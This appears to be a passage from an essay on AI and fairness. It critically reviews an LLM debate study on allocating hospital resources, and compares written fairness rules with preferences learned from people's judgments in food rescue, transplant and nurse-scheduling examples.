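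Models also influence people's ideas of fairness. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets, cites evidence that exposure to models' political preferences measurably changes people's choices about distribution. If so, surveys of what people consider fair may partly reflect what chatbots have told them.

### Fairness from a debate between models

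In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) propose that fairness can arise from negotiation between models even if neither is fair alone. They used LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two older open models. In each debate, two agents spent three rounds dividing scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight invented patients. The first agent could consult documents on one of six ethical theories. The second either had no special guidance or was told to favour some demographic groups over medical need. The combinations of 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent made 600 debates.

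One measure was the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. The table shows the averages when the first agent had documents on Rawls:

| Opponent | First agent's final proposal | Opponent's final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No special guidance | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| Biased | 0.593 | 0.061 |

These scores support a weaker conclusion than Chaki and colleagues' description of the first agent as a corrective patch on the biased one. After three rounds, the biased agent still proposed giving the worst-off patient almost nothing, and the first agent's proposal was worse than it had been against a neutral opponent. The scores are also for two separate proposals, so a hospital would still need someone to choose between them. The measure can also overstate how well needs are met, because it counts any amount of a resource as fully meeting the need for it, even one hour of nursing for a patient who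 needs 20.

Another result relevant to the fourth premise is that giving a model documents on a theory did not make it optimize for that theory. Against a neutral opponent, an agent with documents on utilitarianism scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure, lower than the 5.541 scored by an agent with documents on the priority view.

Chaki and colleagues attribute the failure to agree on a fair outcome to Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules for combining rankings and does not explain why a biased agent stayed biased. The agent's instructions to be biased are enough to explain that. Neither agent represented a person with something at stake, so the study does not show how such debates would go if each model were bargaining for a client.

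### Written rules or learned judgments

A designer can write people's values as constraints or have a program learn them from people's judgments. Written constraints give people a specific rule to cite. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' framework, the program maximizes expected total reward subject to fairness constraints, each with its own limit. An official can read the limits, change one and compare the resulting policies. If the limit is three jobs, a worker who gets a fourth can prove the breach without knowing how the planner works.

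One recipient in the food study chose his written rule over the learned formula, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his later choices and the formula predicted 90%. He believed that policy should follow from principles, and he distrusted his own case-by-case answers. When an answer conflicted with the rule, he thought the answer might be wrong.

Rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. A limit of three jobs, for example, makes no allowance for a worker who has just come back from surgery. Broader principles avoid that problem but are vague. Freedman and colleagues give the example of "Minimize harm", which a computer might satisfy by killing everyone.

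Learning from judgments uses what people know but cannot easily state as a rule. Among the 14 food-service participants with test results, the learned formulas predicted an average of 83% of new choices, compared with 78% for the written rules. For many participants, the learned formula was more recent than the written rule, which probably helped it. Some participants preferred the learned formula because it weighed the factors with more nuance.

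People can sometimes inspect the values a system has learned. The food-service participants could view their formulas as graphs, because each formula used only a handful of factors. A language model trained on human judgments offers no comparable view of what it has learned. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on the pirate answers, Phi-4 improved on some questions mainly by copying the most common answer, and Gemma's accuracy on questions about swapping fell by more than 40%. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of data, so a larger dataset might work better. A system can also learn people's prejudices. Freedman and colleagues left race out of the patient descriptions, which stops a program from using it directly, but subtler bias can remain.

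Both methods depend on how the designer asks. One staff member at 412 Food Rescue wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her answers to individual cases favoured short trips. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her daily routine, but chose the formula learned from her answers because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Either the rule or the formula could reasonably count as her view of fairness.

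Freedman and colleagues' design combines the two methods. People decide which characteristics may count, a program learns how much they count, and a fixed rule ensures that the weights never reduce the number of transplants in a match run. A hospital could schedule nurses similarly, with a written limit on night shifts and learned preferences about who works which nights. Errors in the learned preferences would then affect only the choices that the limit leaves open. The nurses would also need a say in any later change to the limit. Otherwise, the hospital could consult them when it introduces the system, then raise the limit a month later without asking them.
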